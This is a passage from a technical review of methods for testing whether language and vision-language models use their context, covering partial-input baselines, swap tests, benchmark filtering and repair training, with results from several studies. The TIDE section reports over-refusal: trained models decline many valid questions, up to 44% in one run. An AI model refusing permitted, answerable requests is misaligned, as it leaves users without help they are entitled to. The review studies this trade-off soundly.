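| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
| Weakener | Strengthener | 76 |
| Strengthener | Weakener | 75 |

(All figures are percentages.)

A model that always predicted the original label would score zero on these items. RoBERTa averaged about 73% on the SNLI edits and 76% on the others, so it was using the edited sentences.

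The word-counting model scored only 16% and 24.3%, even though it also had the full input. Its scores are low partly because the selection favoured items where it had been right about the old label. They still show that the edits hadn't introduced an obvious word that gave away the new answer.

The exception is the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa got 21 of 50 right. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate is between roughly 28% and 56%, so it is probably well below the others. The study doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that crowd workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail the caption didn't mention. If RoBERTa had learned to treat such details as a sign of "neutral", it could have kept that label even when the new premise supplied the detail.

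RoBERTa also did worse on the edited items than on ordinary ones, where it scored 91% on SNLI and 82% on δ-SNLI. The artifacts may have caused some of the extra errors, or the new sentences may have been harder. The study's title therefore slightly overstates its results. According to its more careful conclusion, a high partial-input score shows that a model trained on the full input might be ignoring the context, but is "insufficient to prove" that it does.

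### Cues that some models use and others don't

The presence of a cue in a benchmark does not prove that models use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a model reads an AI agent's log and identifies the step where the agent went wrong. One set has 311 logs of an agent playing a text game, with 30 steps each. The benchmark's creators made the agent fail by inserting an error at one step, and the steps after it contain no written reasoning. Picking the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what it says, therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time.

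GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 could all have used this cue, but they scored only between 56% and 59%. To test directly whether they used it, Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to each empty reasoning field after the error, so that the reasoning ran to step 30. Of the three models' 536 answers that had correctly identified the faulty step, only one changed to step 30.

The result was very different for small models that the researchers fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels. These models scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original logs. When the researchers filled the empty fields with reasoning about the game, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 98 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 31 to 36 points. Before fine-tuning, the same text had lowered the larger model's score by only 4.5 points.

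The fine-tuned models rarely chose step 30 after the change. Most of their new mistakes fell after the error, so a tester who counted only answers that moved to the cue's new position would have missed most of them. It is safer to record the loss of accuracy as well.

### How much training rewards reading

Ahmed and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a dataset with strong cues might produce a model that doesn't read its context. They write about images, but the result holds for any kind of context.

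Let *Q* be the question, *C* the context and *A* the right answer. The training loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A model can't do better than to give every answer its true probability given what the model uses. For the best possible non-reader, that is the probability of the answer given the question, and the loss is $H(A \mid Q)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. For the best possible reader, the loss is $H(A \mid Q, C)$, the uncertainty that remains once both are known. The difference is

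$$L_{\text{non-reader}} - L_{\text{reader}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, C) = I(A; C \mid Q)$$

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the context adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. If it is very small, the best possible model that ignores the context has almost the same training loss as the best possible model that reads it, so a low loss doesn't show which one training has produced.

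Suppose every question has two possible answers. The question alone makes one of them 90% likely, and the context always settles the matter. The reader's loss is zero. The non-reader's loss, using logarithms to base 2, is

$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

Reading the context saves 0.469 bits per question. It would save a full bit if the question gave no hint of the answer, but only 0.081 bits if the question alone made one answer 99% likely.

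In this example, reading still lowers the loss by nearly half as much as it would with no cue, even though the non-reader gets 90% of questions right and retains 80% of its above-chance accuracy. Most of that reduction comes from the one question in ten with the unlikely answer, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A benchmark can therefore have very high ablated accuracy and still give a model a substantial training incentive to learn to read.

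Ahmed and colleagues point out that their proof shows only that a low loss can't rule out a non-reader, not that training will produce one. Whenever the context adds any information, the perfect reader has a strictly lower loss. The result also applies to the training data as a whole, so the cues in RACE matter a great deal for a model that learned only from RACE. But a large language model also learns from a huge amount of other text in which earlier sentences are essential for predicting later ones, so it may have learned to read long before it is given a benchmark with strong cues.

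A tester also can't calculate the information from the two accuracies. Suppose the example is changed so that the context never settles the answer. For half the questions, it raises the probability of the likely answer to 99%, and for the other half, it lowers it to 81%. The likely answer is still always the best choice, so a model that reads the context and one that doesn't both get 90% right. But the context still adds about 0.078 bits of information, because it separates the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

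Accuracy also depends on the model's skill. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial and open models with and without images in ten fields. The average gain from the image ranged from 1.2 percentage points on medical questions from MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. The small medical gain could mean that the images add little information to the questions, or that they add a lot but these models couldn't make it out. The researchers warn that the gains do not estimate the information in their formula.

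### Patterns hidden in the combination

If ablated accuracy is at chance, the remaining input may still contain cues that this model didn't find, or an unfamiliar filler may have disrupted the model. Even if no model could beat chance on any single part of the input, the dataset could still be trivially easy.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate this with a simple code. Their first attempt made three copies of every SNLI item, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence three times with three different labels, so it can't beat chance. But a premise-only model would notice the trick at once. In the next version, they hid the label in a combination of two code words, with A, C or E in the premise and B, D or F in the hypothesis:

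| Premise contains | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If a model sees only A in the premise, entailment, neutral and contradiction are equally likely, and the same is true if it sees only B in the hypothesis. In either case it scores 33%. A model that sees A and B together can look up "entailment", and it can label every example correctly after memorizing nine combinations.

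The baselines score exactly at chance only if the items contain nothing but the code words. Feng and colleagues describe such a dataset, which has just the nine combinations. If the code words were added to ordinary SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only model could still use the usual artifacts.

The context, which is the premise, is also highly informative here. Its code word adds $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits about the label once the hypothesis's code word is known, the maximum for three equally likely labels. Training therefore strongly rewards a model for using both parts, and the model does use both, but it doesn't need to understand either sentence. Neither a high $I(A; C \mid Q)$ nor a low ablated accuracy proves that a dataset is sound.

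A model can need the passage to answer correctly without understanding it. Suppose the right option in a reading test always shares more words with the passage than the wrong ones do. A program that counts shared words would get every question right with the passage, but would score at chance without it because it would have nothing to compare the options with.

Feng and colleagues also looked for hidden combinations in the real SNLI by training a BERT model on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise.

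| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.1 |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | 74.6 |
| Hypothesis and full premise | 88.3 |

The extra word raised accuracy by 4.5 points. This gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model had missed, which other researchers had treated as the "hard" part of the dataset. The gain is also about a quarter of what the whole premise adds.

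In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, while the model given the extra word correctly predicted contradiction. This is because the most similar training items include several captions of children smiling at a camera, each paired with a hypothesis about a crying child and labeled "contradiction".

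Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to people. That is a little too strict here, since children in photographs tend to smile at the camera, and a thoughtful guesser might use that fact. But the model didn't read a premise, and a test that removed the whole premise would not have revealed the pattern.

A dataset that defeats partial-input models may still contain shortcuts that a stronger model can use. The wrong answers in SWAG, a dataset about what happens next in a scene, were chosen because they fooled a group of simple models, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, given the full input, still solved the dataset easily, and it might have done so by finding other shortcuts.

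### Swapping in an unrelated premise

The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test of Elazar and colleagues is a stronger check on a finished model than withholding the context. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary items and discard those where it gives the default label, such as "neutral" or "no answer".
2. For each remaining item, replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen item in the same part of the dataset. Do this five times.
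3. Report the share of swaps after which the answer changes.

An unrelated premise should lead to the default label, so a model that reads the premise should nearly always change its answer. A model that never uses the premise would always keep its original answer and score zero.

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned twelve language models on several inference datasets. MNLI draws its pairs from many kinds of writing, WANLI combines machine-written items with human checking, and RTE asks only whether one text follows from another. They also trained the same kinds of model on part of each item, to measure the artifacts:

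| Dataset | Majority-answer baseline | Best partial-input score | Answers changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| MNLI | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |

(All figures are percentages. The ranges leave out models that hadn't learned the task.)

The models nearly always changed their answers after a swap on datasets with weak artifacts. On MNLI, where the artifacts were strong, they often kept an answer that the new premise didn't support. T5-large answered 89.3% of ordinary MNLI items correctly but changed its answer after only 71.5% of swaps. Training on swapped pairs can largely remove this weakness.

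The base version of T5-1.1 had the lowest score, 46.9%. It got 60.9% on ordinary MNLI items, while a copy trained on the hypotheses alone got 56.4%. In this case, several measurements indicate that the model had learned little from the premises.

On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, the models changed their answers after 97.6% to 99.5% of swaps. Elazar and colleagues also trained a DeBERTa model on SQuAD 2.0 questions paired with random passages into which they had inserted the correct answer. The model scored 98.5%, compared with 89.6% on the real task, because it only had to find the phrase that didn't belong. The 98.5% is therefore poor evidence of artifacts in SQuAD 2.0, so these results don't show that a dataset can have enormous artifacts without affecting how its models behave. The contrast between MNLI and the other inference datasets is the more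 reliable finding.

### How the swap test can mislead

The test depends on the swapped pairs being unrelated, which was true of nearly all the pairs that the researchers checked in the ten datasets they kept. They dropped SNLI because "neutral" was the correct label for only 70% of its swapped pairs. Many SNLI captions mention a man or a woman, so two random captions often seem to describe the same person doing incompatible things, which makes the pair a contradiction. Even if all 50 pairs checked in a dataset were unrelated, about 6% of its swapped pairs could still be related, so a score a few points below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the model made mistakes.

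A model can also pass without understanding either sentence. Suppose it answers "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis share many words and "neutral" when they don't. A random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, so the model would change its answer almost every time. But it would also wrongly answer that "The ferry passed the tanker" entails "The tanker passed the ferry". Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the score alongside results from other tests, including ones with misleading overlap. The models with near-perfect scores on SQuAD 2.0 could likewise be checking only whether the passage is on the same subject as the question.

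Low scores are ambiguous too. A model that finds nothing useful in the premise may fall back on the hypothesis, as the reader in the Warsaw example fell back on memory. It would then keep its answer after many swaps, although a relevant premise could have changed that answer. This may partly explain why the two studies of inference models disagree. Srikanth and Rudinger gave RoBERTa relevant premises that supported a new label and found that it usually predicted that label. Elazar and colleagues gave models irrelevant premises and found that whether the models responded depended on the dataset. The studies also used different datasets, so comparing them can't show how much the type of premise matters.

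Accuracy can rise while the swap score falls. With no worked examples in its prompt, a GPT-3 model got 53.7% of MNLI right and changed its answer after 92.9% of swaps. With nine examples, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but it changed its answer after only 62.0% of swaps. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized parts of the dataset, but that doesn't obviously explain why a few examples made such a difference. The examples may have taught the model patterns specific to the dataset along with the task. Without them, the model may also have tended to answer "neutral", which would make it switch easily after a swap.

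The test also skips every item that the model originally labeled "neutral", so it can't detect a model that chooses that label without reading the premise.

For multiple-choice questions, an edited passage avoids several of these problems, although somebody has to write and check each edit. In the ferry item, exchanging the two names gives "Jonas caught the first sailing of the week. Ilse overslept and took the next one." The right answer changes from Thursday to Monday, but the passage contains the same words, so counting shared words can't distinguish the two versions. The passage is also still relevant, so it gives the model no reason to guess. If the tester gives credit only when the model gets both versions right, a model that ignores the passage will score zero.

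### Which conclusions the results support

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A partial-input baseline scores well above chance | The dataset contains patterns that predict the answer | Whether a model trained on full items uses them |
| A finished model has high ablated accuracy | It can answer many items from the remaining input and its own knowledge | Whether it uses the context when it has it |
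| High ablated accuracy, and answers follow edited contexts | The model reads its context on those items and has something to fall back on | How it responds to other wording or other kinds of edit |
| High ablated accuracy, and answers stay the same after edits | The model isn't using the edited information on those items | Whether it relies on memory, on artifacts or on both |
| Ablated accuracy is at chance and full accuracy is high | The model's success depends on the removed part, unless the filler disrupted it | Whether it understands that part or matches words, and whether another model could do without it |
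| Every partial-input baseline scores at chance | These baselines found no usable pattern in any single part | Whether a combination of parts gives the answer away |
| Few answers change after a swap | The model often gives answers that its context doesn't support | Whether it would follow a relevant context |
| Nearly all answers change after a swap | The model responds to whether the parts fit together | Whether it judges the fit by meaning or by shared words |

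## Repairing the dataset or the model after a failed test

High ablated accuracy may call for a change to the benchmark, the model or both. Faulty items can be rewritten, as Balepur, Desai and Rudinger did with the car engine item, but someone has to rewrite each one. Dropping the items that models can answer from partial input is quicker. To repair a model, researchers usually train it to reject items in which something is missing or mismatched.

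### Dropping what models can answer without the image

Asadi and colleagues call their filter B-Clean. It has four steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and list the questions each one gets right.
2. Remove every question that appears on at least one list.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then remove whatever else it answers correctly.
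4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

They applied the filter, without the optional step, to three models and three benchmarks. Between 23% and 26% of the questions survived.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
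| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

(Scores are percentages with the images, before and after cleaning.)

On MMMU-Pro, the models still got about 70% right on questions that none of them had answered correctly without the image, which is good evidence that they use the images. On MicroVQA, their accuracy on such questions fell to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 had given about 641 right answers on the full MicroVQA, and only 37 of them were to questions that remained after the filtering.

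Gemini-3-Pro had seemed to depend on the images in MicroVQA more than the other two models did, but about 660 of its 717 right answers with the images were to removed questions. It had answered only 335 questions without an image, so at least 325 of the removed questions were ones it answered only with the image but another model answered without it. Some of the other models' right answers were surely lucky guesses. Gemini-3-Pro may also have been able to work out some answers from the text but declined to give them without an image.

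The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, and Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that success without images had inflated the original rankings. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place, and they are now only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. By McNemar's test, a gap of ten is significant only if there are at most 26 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, which is unlikely when each gets about 40% of 514 questions right. The more solid finding is that GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared.

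### How many items guessing removes

The filter also drops questions that a model got right by luck. A guesser misses a question with *k* options with probability 1 − 1/*k*. If *m* models guess independently, the chance that at least one is right, and the filter drops the question, is

$$P(\text{dropped}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^m$$

With three models, this is 57.8% for four options and 48.8% for five. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of the questions in a sound benchmark. It actually removed 74% to 77%, well above that, so the models did have useful information without the images.

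A rough calculation for MicroVQA shows how many sound questions the filter may discard. Suppose the text gives away the answer to some questions, and all three models guess on the rest. Then 51.2% of the sound questions would survive the filter, so the 240 survivors would come from about 469. The filter would have removed about 229 sound questions along with 573 bad ones. The true number of sound questions lost is probably smaller, because real models often share the same wrong preferences and so their guesses overlap.

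Ahmed and colleagues compared the B-Clean rule with guessing on 4,751 questions from ten fields, using five models:

| Format | Flagged by the rule | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, two to ten options | 61.0 | 69.9 |
| Yes or no | 86.2 | 96.9 |
| Other open questions | 17.5 | no chance level |

(All figures are percentages.)

The rule flagged fewer multiple-choice questions than five random guessers would have. However, the models averaged 57% on MicroVQA without the images, counting only questions they replied to both with and without them, so the low count doesn't mean they were only guessing. Models that decline to answer, return nothing or share mistakes produce a shorter combined list of flagged questions than independent guessers do.

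MMMU-Pro also distorts the total. The five models averaged only 10% on it even with the images, probably because the researchers capped most replies at 128 tokens, which cut off longer answers. The rule flagged 30% of the MMMU-Pro questions, while guessing would have flagged 77%. Without MMMU-Pro, the rule flagged about 70% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with about 68% for guessing. Either way, the number of flagged questions doesn't show whether the models knew the answers or guessed correctly. Ahmed and colleagues put more weight on the open-ended questions and on average accuracy without the image.

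The problem grows with every model added, and ten guessers would remove 94% of four-option questions. Stricter rules lose far fewer sound questions:

| Rule for dropping a four-option question | Share dropped by luck alone |
|---|---|
| Any of five models is right | 76.3 |
| Any of three models is right | 57.8 |
| At least two of three are right | 15.6 |
| All three are right | 1.6 |

(All figures are percentages.)

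Eltahir and colleagues used the two-of-three rule on QuALITY. O'Brien and colleagues required all three models to be right before removing a question from WMDP-Bio, with the drawback of keeping questions that only one model could answer. Asking each model several times with the options in a different order helps filter out correct answers that come from happening to pick the right letter. It doesn't help if a model consistently prefers one option's wording for no good reason, because on a quarter of the questions that option will be correct in every order.

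### Why a cleaned score can fall below chance

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A guesser would score between 14.9% and 25.1% on 240 such questions in 95% of runs, so the result could be due to chance, but the filter is also a reason to expect a low score.

On every surviving question, GPT-5.1's answer without the image was wrong, or the question would have gone. If it gives the same answer again when it has the image, it is wrong again. Let *s* be the share of surviving questions on which the model repeats its earlier answer, and suppose that it otherwise picks at random among the other *k* − 1 options. Its accuracy is then

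$$\frac{1 - s}{k - 1}$$

A model that made a new random guess on each question would repeat its earlier answer a fifth of the time and score 20%. A model that repeated its answer on 38% of the questions would score about 15.5%, almost exactly GPT-5.1's result. A model that always ignored the image and repeated all its earlier answers would score zero, however many of the original questions it could answer.

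The filter also disproportionately keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong option. A model that sensibly combines the wording with the context will score lower on these than on typical questions.

For these reasons, the cleaned score doesn't measure a model's ability to read images. Asadi and colleagues say that it allows only relative comparisons among the models used for the filtering. Any other model would have an unfair advantage, because the filtering didn't remove the questions it could answer without the image. The gain from adding images isn't a useful measure on the cleaned set either, because the filtering models' accuracy without images is zero there by construction.

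A tester can avoid some of this by filtering with models that aren't part of the comparison, as Eltahir and colleagues did. Each new model still needs its own check, since it may use cues that the filtering models missed.

### Training on damaged inputs

Shah and colleagues tried to repair the model instead. They replaced the usual loss with the true-or-false loss, which makes the model less likely to choose an altered wrong option. They also added damaged training examples.

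During training, their procedure damages some of the triples of context, question and option text, and labels every damaged one "wrong":

- It damages the right option's triple 20% of the time, by blanking or exchanging one of the three parts, chosen at random.
- It damages each wrong option's triple 80% of the time, by blanking or exchanging the context or the option text, but never the question.

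The new examples are meant to ensure that no two of the three parts (passage, question and answer option) are enough to label an option "right". If the question is missing, for instance, an option no longer gets that label just because it matches the passage. Nobody has to write or label these examples by hand.

| Dataset | Training | Full input | Altered wrong option | No option | No question | No context |
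|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARISTO | usual | 78.3 | 25.4 | 46.8 | 55.3 | 63.8 |
| ARISTO | new | 75.8 | 55.5 | 26.9 | 35.4 | 42.4 |
| RACE | usual | 84.8 | 45.8 | not run | 62.8 | 49.1 |
| RACE | new | 83.9 | 72.4 | not run | 12.4 | 20.6 |
| QASC | usual | 85.2 | 7.9 | 50.2 | 34.3 | 55.8 |
| QASC | new | 82.6 | 38.0 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 34.7 |

(All figures are percentages.)

Accuracy on full inputs fell by no more than 2.6 points, while accuracy on every ablated input dropped sharply. Most of these drops came from the damaged examples. With the new loss alone, the RACE model still scored 60.0% without the question and 49.4% without the passage, and the QASC model's score without the question rose from 34.3% to 39.2%.

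Shah and colleagues conclude that the new model gets its accuracy by relying heavily on the context, whereas the old one exploited artifacts. The scores on blanked test items are weak support for this, because those items contain the same special symbol as the blanked training examples. The model may have learned that this symbol means "wrong" and still treat complete items much as before. The scores on items with altered wrong options are better evidence, since nothing like those options occurred in training. Compared with using the new loss alone, adding the blanked training examples raised accuracy on these altered items from 41.6% to 55.5% on ARISTO and from 11.1% to 38.0% on QASC, but lowered it slightly on RACE.

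### Reading, or marking down the right option

Without the question, the model scored 12.4% on RACE, half the chance level. It may have learned to lower the right option's score when the question is missing. Training encourages this because the question is blanked only for right options, in about one item in 30, so nothing trains the model to lower the scores of wrong options when the question is blank.

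Blank passages, by contrast, occur about 18 times as often with wrong options as with right ones, so the model can learn to reject any option paired with a blank passage without identifying the right one. This fits the score without the passage, 20.6%, which is much closer to chance.

There is also a striking numerical match. The original model picked the right option on 62.8% of RACE items without the question. If the new model avoided whatever the original would have picked and chose at random among the other three, it would score

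$$\frac{100 - 62.8}{3} = 12.4\%$$

This may be a coincidence, since the same rule fails on the other datasets. It predicts 14.9% on ARISTO, where the new model scored 35.4%, and 9.4% on QASC, where the new model scored 12.3%. Training on RACE may have instilled the habit more thoroughly because the dataset is larger. One pass through its training data took four hours, compared with less than an hour for each of the others.

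The scoring method might also matter. A true-or-false model can label all four options false, which is sensible when the question is missing, and Shah and colleagues don't state how they score such an item. If they count it as wrong, a model that labeled every option false would score far below chance without being biased against the right option. If they always take the highest-scoring option, bias is the more likely explanation. Saving the four scores for each item would distinguish the two explanations, because a biased model would rank the right option last unusually often.

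Blanking the question for all of an item's options at once during training, and labelling them all "wrong", would remove that incentive. The paper's main text describes changing the question for all the options, but the detailed steps in its appendix change it only for the right one. Following those steps literally on RACE would also mislabel about one right option in 30. One step replaces the right option's context with that of a wrong option, but in RACE all four options share a passage, so the input would stay the same while the label became "wrong".

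### Training on swapped pairs

Elazar and colleagues used their swap test to make training data for inference models. For each training pair whose label isn't "neutral", they added a copy with a randomly chosen premise and the label "neutral". With three equally common labels, this makes the training set about two thirds larger. Unlike the labels in the RACE procedure, "neutral" is correct for nearly all of these pairs, so training on them rarely penalizes the model for a correct answer.

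After the repair, the share of swaps that made T5-large change its answer on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary items stayed at 89.3%.

Adding swapped pairs to GPT-3's prompt as worked examples was less successful. GPT-3 changed its answer after 76.7% of swaps, up from 66.2%, but its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%. The gain is somewhat uncertain because the same prompt without swapped pairs scored 62.0% on the swap test in the researchers' main results. To check whether the gain came from a greater readiness to answer "neutral", they also tried a prompt with extra neutral examples but no swapped pairs. GPT-3 then scored 69.3% on the swap test with 78.1% accuracy, so the extra neutral examples account for only part of the gain and didn't lower accuracy.

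T5-large's near-perfect score has the same weakness as the low ablated scores on RACE, because the same procedure produced the training examples and the test items. The model may have learned only to recognize unrelated topics.

### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues designed a two-stage method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), to get vision-language models to decline to answer when the image is blank or unrelated to the question.

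The contrast stage trains only the projector, the part that converts image features into vectors the language model can use. For each question, it compares the right image with four wrong ones. If $c_0$ is the similarity between the question's vector and the right image's, and $c_1$ to $c_4$ are the similarities for the wrong images, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{c_0/0.2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{c_j/0.2}}$$

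If all five images seemed equally relevant, the loss would be log 5, or about 1.61. It falls as the right image stands out.

The declining stage then trains small add-on weights in the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times, with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer when the question has its own image and to decline in the other three cases.

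Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the image can't minimize the usual loss plus a contrast term. The contrast term in the proof is based on how much an image raises the probability of the answer, and it differs from the one they used when they ran TIDE. When they trained with the proof's version, the rate of unsupported answers stayed near its original level. The evidence for TIDE as they ran it therefore comes from the experiments.

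They trained ten models, some more than once, for 15 runs in total, and tested each on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with a black or wrong image. Afterwards, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. GPT-5.5 judged the replies, slightly too strictly. In a sample that people also checked, they put the rate of unsupported answers from the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 39.4%, while GPT-5.5 put it at 44.8%. After TIDE, the rates were 11.8% and 13.9%.

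Averaged over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% for images from another field. For wrong images from the same field, it fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. This case most requires the model to read the image, because one chest X-ray looks much like another.

However, the model also declines more valid questions, 14.8% compared with 2.6% before. The new rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs that differed only in their random seed. One run of InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

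How much this matters depends on how often images are missing or wrong. If that happens in 100 of 10,000 requests, then at Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rates, TIDE would prevent about 36 unsupported answers and add about 1,200 needless refusals. Many of these refusals may replace wrong answers, because the model's accuracy on valid questions stayed about the same. A developer can make the trained model less cautious by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from 6.0% to 10.3%.

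### What the training examples have to contain

Retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different examples showed which ones mattered. These runs used only the declining stage:

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Valid images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
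| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| Valid, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Valid, black and randomly chosen wrong images | 0.0 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 24.0 |

(All figures are percentages. The three middle columns give the rate of unsupported answers.)

Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem much worse, so a developer who trains a model only on valid question-image pairs may remove most of its existing tendency to flag bad images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images helped little, because nothing in that training linked declining to the image. Carefully chosen wrong images worked no better than random ones.

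The contrast stage seems to add little. On the same questions, one run with both stages gave 6.0% unsupported answers and declined 29.2% of valid questions, compared with 6.1% and 22.2% for the declining stage alone. On another benchmark, MMStar, both stages together did slightly better than the declining stage alone, with 5.2% unsupported answers compared with 7.3%.

Developers who can't retrain a model can screen its inputs instead. Ahmed and colleagues used SigLIP to reject images that didn't seem to fit the question, and let the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer the rest. This also gave 6.0% unsupported answers, and declined 25.8% of valid questions. But it answered only 38.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 45.4% after TIDE and 55.2% for the original model without screening. Instructing the model to decline when appropriate gave 7.0% unsupported answers, but the model then declined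 38.0% of valid questions.

### Penalizing confidence did not improve generalization

Training a model to be cautious about damaged inputs might also teach it to read better. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested this in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found no such benefit.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and damaged the inputs in four ways: deleting the question, deleting function words, shuffling the words in each sentence and shuffling the sentences. The loss was

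$$L = L_{\text{answer}} - \lambda H$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss on intact items, *H* is the entropy of the model's predictions on damaged ones, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible answers, so this loss rewards the model for being unsure about damaged items.

The models usually learned this for the kind of damage they trained on, but often not for others. When BERT trained with deleted questions, its entropy on such items rose from 7.0 to the maximum of 11.9. On items without function words, it only rose from 3.4 to 3.7. Training on all four kinds together made RoBERTa unsure about all of them, with no loss of accuracy on SQuAD. The researchers then tested it on five other datasets:

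| Damage used in training | SQuAD | SearchQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 30.7 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Question deleted | 91.2 | 31.5 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Sentences shuffled | 91.3 | 28.6 | 66.2 | 17.5 | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| All four kinds | 91.3 | 14.4 | 66.5 | 25.3 | 63.6 | 60.6 |

(All figures are F1 scores for RoBERTa, averaged over three runs.)

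Of the four perturbations, only deleting the question is zero-information, and training on it made almost no difference anywhere. Training on shuffled sentences badly hurt performance on Natural Questions. This may be because shuffled sentences often still contain the answer. People given such passages reached an F1 of 53.2, compared with 0.1 when the question was missing. Rewarding a model for low confidence on text that does answer the question could also lower its confidence on unfamiliar but valid passages. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the perturbed inputs are too unnatural for a model to learn anything useful from them about natural ones.

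None of the training improved scores on SQuAD passages with a misleading sentence added, either. RoBERTa's F1 on one such set was 62.6 after ordinary training and 61.9 after training with all four kinds of damage.

TIDE's results are compatible with this. It reduced unsupported answers from 38.0% to 5.2% on MMStar, which it hadn't trained on. But on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the picture, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error. TIDE taught the model when to decline, but there is no sign that it improved how the model reads images.

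### Held-out tests for a repaired model

A repaired model will usually pass the test that its training imitated, so it needs tests that differ from the training in specific ways.

1. *New items with nothing in common with the training set.* Ahmed and colleagues grouped all questions that shared an image or had the same wording, and put each whole group into either training or testing. They had already looked at many of the test questions during development, so they also reported results for 288 that they hadn't. Unsupported answers fell there too, from between 39.6% and 86.3% to between 2.0% and 12.0%.

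2. *A different filler.* If the training used a blank marker, the test should include a passage from another item. If it used black images, the test should include noise and no image at all.

3. *A subject left out of training.* Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B ten times, each time without one of the ten fields, and tested it on the missing field. Unsupported answers averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for training on all ten.

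4. *Edited contexts that change the right answer.* The ferry passage with the two names exchanged is an example. A model that has only learned to spot blanks and mismatches gains nothing here, because both versions of the passage fit the question.

5. *Wrong answers with misleading word overlap.* These catch a model that has learned to check whether the parts of an item share a topic or vocabulary. Elazar and colleagues give the inference benchmark HANS as an example of a test that a model relying on word overlap would fail, even if it did well on swaps.

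6. *Valid items from other sources.* Accuracy on the original dataset isn't enough, since RoBERTa lost more than half of its F1 on Natural Questions while its SQuAD score stayed the same. For a model that can decline, the tester should also report how often it declines valid items.

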